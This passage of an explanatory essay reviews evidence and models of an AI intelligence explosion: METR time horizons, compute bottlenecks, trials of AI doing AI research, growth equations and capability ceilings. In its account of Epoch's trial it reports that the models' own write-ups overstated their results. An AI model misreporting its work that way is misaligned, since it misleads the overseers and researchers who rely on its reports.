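Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which makes an explosion look easier than it might be. His treatment of the most capable AIs probably makes one look harder. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in his model only as an efficiency gain. He also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so the model can't describe fully automated research. Computing power grew during the years he studied, so he may attribute to researchers progress that extra chips made possible.

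### METR's time horizon

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 categories of work and rated how automated each is, but Tadepalli couldn't use the individual ratings because the company published only totals. He relied instead on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR gives models software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. A model has a time horizon of four hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The best models' horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or about every 131 days measured from 2023.

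To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates how much research work consists of long tasks from how long 96 of METR's tasks take people. On his main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

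The 96 tasks may not reflect how researchers spend their time, because METR chose them to test models. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. At that rate, people in the same example would still do about 17% of research after three doublings.

A task's length is also different from its difficulty. Cleaning a large dataset might take a person a week but need little skill, while an expert might see in ten minutes why an experiment failed and a beginner might never work it out. Forethought notes that tests of AI research tend to use self-contained, well-defined problems that give quick feedback. Real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result. AI models' time horizons on METR's tasks could keep doubling while the models improved little at these parts of research.

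The 50% success rate is less of a problem than it looks, because the capability estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on how long it is. METR found the same doubling time at an 80% success rate.

The measure has become less reliable for the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about the test. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly but getting harder to measure.

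Even a perfect measure of time horizon would give late warning of an explosion. METR (2026) pointed out in July that gains in capability can be measured only once a model has them, and that it is hard to separate AI's contribution from the effects of human research and extra computing power. If the horizon doubled every two months, AI might be speeding up its own development, or the company might just have bought more chips.

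### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AIs. If a company doubled its AI researchers every month but kept the same number of chips for experiments, the researchers would spend more and more of their time waiting to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments as one of four possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, chips for running AIs and chips for training them.

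Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, enough extra labour can replace computing power. If it is below one, research eventually stalls without more computing power, however many researchers there are. A software intelligence explosion would then be possible only if improvements became easier to find as software got better, and in that case human researchers could set one off by themselves.

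Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. The data had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above one.

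Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. To test an idea properly, a company may need an experiment nearly as large as its best model, and the cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

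We can't tell from the data which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for how OpenAI split its computing power between research and training in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This meant assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. They also estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

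The two results show that the disagreement is about how many experiments a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more and more of them. If a researcher can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run an experiment of that size. But Whitfill and Wu observe that better software doesn't increase the number of experiments near the size of the best model, because it improves the best model too. If software becomes ten times as efficient, each experiment can be ten times as ambitious, but the chips can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

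So a lot depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is good evidence that small experiments can tell researchers a lot about large models. It is weaker evidence that they can identify the best new ideas. Many past efficiency improvements worked best in large models, so a small experiment might miss the most important ones.

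Training takes time as well as chips, so AIs can't improve their successors faster than companies can train them. Eth and Davidson reply that some gains in efficiency could go into shorter training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train its next model in a third of the time and still get the equivalent of ten times as much computing. Training time would delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent one, as long as each run could be shorter than the last.

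### Can AI do AI research yet?

Growth models assume that AI can take over research, and a few groups have tested this directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a trial in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models in the main trial had never seen the paper that introduced the method.

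GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. The models' own write-ups overstated these results. In a loop where AIs had to judge each other's work, false successes like these could pile up from one round to the next.

Owen (2026), the full account of Epoch's trial, reports that two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task either. These models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results show how well they could use the idea but reveal little about whether they could have invented it.

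The trial set a high standard because the human method came from a successful paper. Most researchers would probably also fail to invent anything as good on the same budget. A fairer comparison would give the same task to a group of ordinary researchers. The trial also relied on a single method, which is a small sample.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a different test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers then judged the agents' papers. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), members of the project recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards.

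The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. A second model failed in the same ways. The agents had a budget of $3,000 (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*), so a larger budget might have helped. The authors also knew their own answers to the questions and may have judged a different approach too harshly. But two small studies with such different designs found much the same weakness, which suggests it was real. In mid-2026, AI was good at carrying out research and much worse at deciding what to try and judging whether it had worked.

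An explosion might not require great ideas if small ones were plentiful enough. AI systems already find small improvements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found some that cut the training time of its language models by 1%, and another system's code for AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, ran over 15% better than the best human versions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts such gains with deeper contributions like Muon, a training method that people developed in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time by 21%, and researchers could build on it.

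In the apple-picking comparison, if AIs can reach only the lower branches, a million of them will strip those branches very quickly and then stop. This would be a burst of progress, like the case in Tadepalli's model where efficiency rises sharply and capability lags. It would become an explosion only if the apples they picked also helped the next AIs reach higher.

### What companies and researchers report

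AI companies describe more automation than these trials suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out a late stage of another's training from fairly vague instructions. OpenAI also says the amount of text its models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major advances, and that people made less than a tenth of the decisions about research direction. It also said no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

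The OpenAI figure measures how much its researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. A researcher who asks for twice as much code may throw most of it away. Anthropic's figure is more relevant, but the few decisions people still make could be the most important ones, which would limit the speed of everything else. Both companies also gain from looking advanced to investors and recruits. METR warns that public reports of AI's contributions favour successes, so it is hard to generalise from these reports.

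Trials of public models may also understate what AI companies can already do. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, says that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to become very good first at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

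These numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Participants could also name something as a severe risk while thinking it unlikely.

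The difference between company researchers and academics is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much these help with their work, which is a reason to trust them more. But they also chose to work at companies that aim to automate research, and their shares may be worth more if the companies succeed. All 25 gave their views before the trials and mathematical results of 2026, which could have shifted their views in either direction.

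## How sharp could the growth be, and where would it stop?

In one version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling of AI efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the last, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, and the equation must stop holding before then. AI would end up 32 times as efficient as it was if growth stopped after five doublings, and about a billion times as efficient if it stopped after thirty.

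Ord tried to work out which loops could produce a curve like this, and what would flatten it.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Most models of self-improvement use an equation in which a capacity *A* grows at a rate of *k* × *A*^*r*. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes half as long, and if *r* is 1.1, each takes about 93% as long. Times that shrink by a fixed percentage always have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. When *r* is 1.1, all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. Under this equation, any growth faster than exponential therefore reaches infinity on a particular date.

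That gap comes from the equation, not from self-improvement. Economists raise *A* to a power because it is convenient, and Ord asks what happens if the rate of growth is some other function, *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), so adding up all the small gains gives the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity:

Time to infinity = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ upwards

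If this integral is finite, the growth is singular. If it isn't, *A* stays finite on every date, however fast it rises.

The function *A* × log *A* falls in the gap. In the table, *A* starts at 2 and its first doubling takes a year.

| Rate of growth proportional to | 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 31 doublings | 1,023 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (exponential) | 1 year | 3 years | 31 years | 1,023 years | Never |
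| *A* × log *A* | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Never |
| *A*² | 1 year | 1.75 years | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

In the middle row, the number of doublings roughly doubles every year. After ten years, *A* has more than 300 digits, but it never becomes infinite.

A rate like this could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form to the ones that reach infinity, since he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

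### The time it takes to go round the loop

Growth equations describe improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Feedback in AI development comes in steps that can last months or years. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker 30 metres away also comes in steps, but each lasts about a tenth of a second, short enough for an engineer to ignore.

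Suppose no round can take less than some minimum time. Then only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't be singular. This holds even if the gains per round become enormous. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for singular growth:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity.

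Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other, as two of his examples show. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and the first round takes a year. In one example, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite, so the growth isn't singular. In the other, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains add up to infinity, so the growth is singular.

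Yet *A* has 620 digits after just over two years of the non-singular growth, while after fifty years of the singular growth it is only about 70. Proving that self-improvement can't be singular would therefore do very little to reassure anyone worried about its speed.

### Solomonoff's doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a singular loop in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's article about the speed explosion. As in that article, the AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

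The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total time to be finite. If the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If they are only *n* times as fast, the total time has no limit.

Now suppose that nobody can complete Solomonoff's loop in less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in all. The next would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

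| Shortest possible round | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 46.5 months | Just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 46.5 months | About 6 years |
| 8 months | 5 years | About 22 years |
| 2 years, so no speed-up | 10 years | 60 years |

If each doubling takes at least one month, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, and its percentage rate stops rising from the fifth doubling onwards. The rise is still very abrupt, because computers go from 32 times to a billion times their starting speed in the following 25 months.

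In the invented example of Intel's chips, making and testing took eight months, and a minimum of that length makes the rise fairly gradual. The sharpness of the growth therefore depends heavily on how long the shortest useful improvement loop takes. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. He thinks every loop probably has a minimum length, and suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

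Adding researchers may not shorten each loop of improvement much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Standard growth models leave out this delay and allow progress to be as fast as you like if enough researchers work at once.

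Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. If it improves as fast as AI researchers multiply, the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate once and progress then continues at a steady exponential pace. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same memories, but that may be a large one-time gain.

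He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He has no measurements of how fast coordination improves, but he suggests getting them by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem. Until someone does this, his argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates for an explosion but only a weak reason to expect slow progress.

### Delay and harder research in one model

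Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a delay in the loop with research that gets harder. His model depends on a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. It measures how much a small improvement in AI helps later research relative to how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If the number is above one, small improvements lead to larger ones. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in the simplest version of the model it doesn't change this number.

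The delay limits the speed here too. However much research effort a company has, a small advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can at most quadruple in a year. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a delay of six months.

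| Strength of feedback | Years until human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Takeoff in the model can last anywhere from less than a school year to longer than most careers. We can't use it to predict which is more likely because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev presents the figures as illustrations. He took the 24 years from surveys of experts. He got the 72 years by placing human-level AI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80% of the way. Placing superintelligence at 70% would reduce the 72 years to 32.

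In the bottom row, the passage to superintelligence takes less time than the six-month delay, so nothing that human-level AI discovers can take effect before superintelligence arrives. The less capable predecessors of human-level AI have already done all the AI research that contributes. At a strength of 3, the self-amplifying period ends well before human-level AI, but it leaves research far enough ahead to cut the later passage from 72 years to 12. A fast takeoff in this model therefore doesn't have to start at the human level, where Good and Chalmers start their chains.

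### When "explosive" describes only the ruler

Between 1957 and 2006, chess programs gained an average of 43 rating points a year, which looks gradual. But ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same gain means their odds of beating a fixed opponent rose by an average of 28% a year, or about 180,000-fold in all.

Taking logarithms can also turn some super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. But it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity rises without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that whether growth is singular depends much less on the choice of scale than whether it is super-exponential.

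How sharp the growth looks depends on the scale when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. If a program gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month, its score rises in a straight line to 100%, while its average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to infinity in ten months. METR's time horizon is similar to the second measure. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

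Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly uses chess to show that a singularity can depend on how intelligence is measured. Suppose a perfect chess program has an intelligence, *I*, of 1, and real programs rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. There is no explosion on this scale. But if intelligence is measured as 1 ÷ (1 − *I*), it rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 in the last few weeks and then to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, because a program that scores 0.999 on it is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

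If another reasonable scale would swap the labels "explosive" and "gradual" without changing the date of any event, the labels describe only the scale. The time between events doesn't depend on the scale. AI systems went from gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, whatever units anyone uses for mathematical ability. The length of a takeoff is therefore more useful to argue about than the shape of its curve, provided that people define its start and end by what machines can do and not by a score.

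### Faster minds or better ones

Growth that is real on any scale may still be growth in speed rather than intelligence. Hutter separates the two by imagining a society of software minds that lives in a simulated world and has more and more computing power.

If extra computing power speeds up simulated minds and their surroundings equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the simulation speed up until they can no longer follow it. It may eventually look like random noise to them, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. So speed could increase enormously without anyone, inside or outside the simulation, observing an explosion in intelligence.

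If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, because there may be only so much to learn from a given amount of information. If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead, no individual becomes smarter, though the society as a whole might. He doubts that adding minds would keep making a society smarter indefinitely, and notes that larger groups don't clearly make better decisions.

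These cases are a useful check on models that count AI researchers or their speed, but they don't show that an explosion would be harmless. If the fast minds control laboratories, factories or weapons, people outside will notice what those minds do, even if they can't judge how intelligent it is.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score between 0 and 1. The score is an agent's average performance across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, an imaginary agent that learns by Solomonoff induction and plans perfectly, has the highest score. No computer could run AIXI, so real machines could only get closer to it.

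A maximum score may still leave a lot of room for improvement in practice, so it doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion, as it first seems to. The amount of room depends on the task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computing, so programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human. Hutter adds that a tiny difference in score near the maximum could still decide who wins a contest, as fractions of a second do in a race.

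He doubted that people were close to the maximum but couldn't rule it out. Fourteen years later, a paper he co-authored with Genewein and colleagues judged it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count. The formal theory gives less support to a fast rise, because known brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal improvement in the score.

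### What could stop the rise

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop far below the near-perfect reasoner that discussions of superintelligence often assume it would produce. A high enough ceiling on problem-solving ability would still allow superintelligence, but different ceilings would result in very different machines.

| Ceiling | Why it exists | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead | Nothing |
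| Resources | The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy | Slow expansion to other stars |
| Hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Method | The best neural network may be far below the best possible AI | A different kind of AI |
| Data | Many skills leave few written records | New observations and practice |

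A loop could also stall below all of these because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

Data may be the first limit AI companies reach. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good human-written text will run out later this decade. Companies can partly replace it with simulations and with models' own attempts at problems, but they need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. No one yet knows how to do that quickly and reliably for every kind of superhuman work.

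One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects a deeper limit, which is that a model trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. He argues that a modern model trained only on what people knew before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to believe that models can only rearrange what people have written. They are weaker evidence about physics or biology, where a new concept has to survive experiments that can't be rushed.

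### How high the ceilings might be

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate some of these ceilings in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measure the room for improvement as an increase in effective compute, counted in powers of ten, so 3 means a thousandfold increase.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
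| Chip technology | About 6 |
| Making more chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Making still more, with all the Sun's energy | About 9 more |

The software figure starts from the human brain, which they estimate does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to need about 10^29 to train. If each of its calculations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would have to become 100,000 times as efficient just to match the brain, which accounts for 5 of the 13 factors of ten.

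The rest is room to improve beyond the human level. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. Davidson and colleagues think that removing these handicaps could add 4 to 12 powers of ten. They use the middle of that range, which brings their total to 13 powers of ten. They describe their work as a rough research note.

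The top of the range from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude is a hundred million times the bottom. Even the step up to the brain assumes that two very different kinds of calculation are equally useful. The chip figure is firmer, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. That minimum allows about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule on ordinary computers, compared with about 10^13 today. Designs that avoid erasing information might do better.

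These estimates conflict with Hutter's 2012 view that an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. Thirteen powers of ten of algorithmic improvement would leave plenty of room for one. Hutter offered little argument for this view, and algorithms have since improved a lot. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year, which would use up the 13 powers of ten in about 27 years. At one doubling a month, it would take less than four years.

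The resulting gain in intelligence depends on how capability scales with effective compute. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, an increase of 13 powers of ten makes AI ten trillion times as capable. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, the same increase produces 13 steps. A critic could therefore accept every figure in the table and still expect machines that are cheap, fast and numerous but not vastly more intelligent than people.

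### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling and gets a curve in four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and each round gets shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. Improvements become harder to find as AI nears the ceiling, and the curve flattens.

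Suppose the shortest round is a month, as in Solomonoff's example, and the ceiling is 13 powers of ten above the starting efficiency, or about 43 doublings. The super-exponential phase lasts nearly four years and makes AI about 32 times as efficient. The exponential phase that follows lasts only a little over three years but contains almost all the rest of the rise, so most of the growth would come after the acceleration had ended.

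People living through this would find it hard to tell which phase they were in. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be super-exponential so far. It might then continue towards a singularity, settle into a steady pace set by the machines, or soon reach a ceiling. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't settle which of these will happen without assumptions about the rest of the curve. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling and how much shorter each round of improvement could become.

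The last phase may not be permanent either. In Burtsev's model, a new method raises the ceiling and can set off another period of self-amplifying growth after the first has died down. A series of short explosions with plateaus between them might take decades, and each plateau would give people some time to adjust. But AI that had stalled near the limit of one method could still look for the next.
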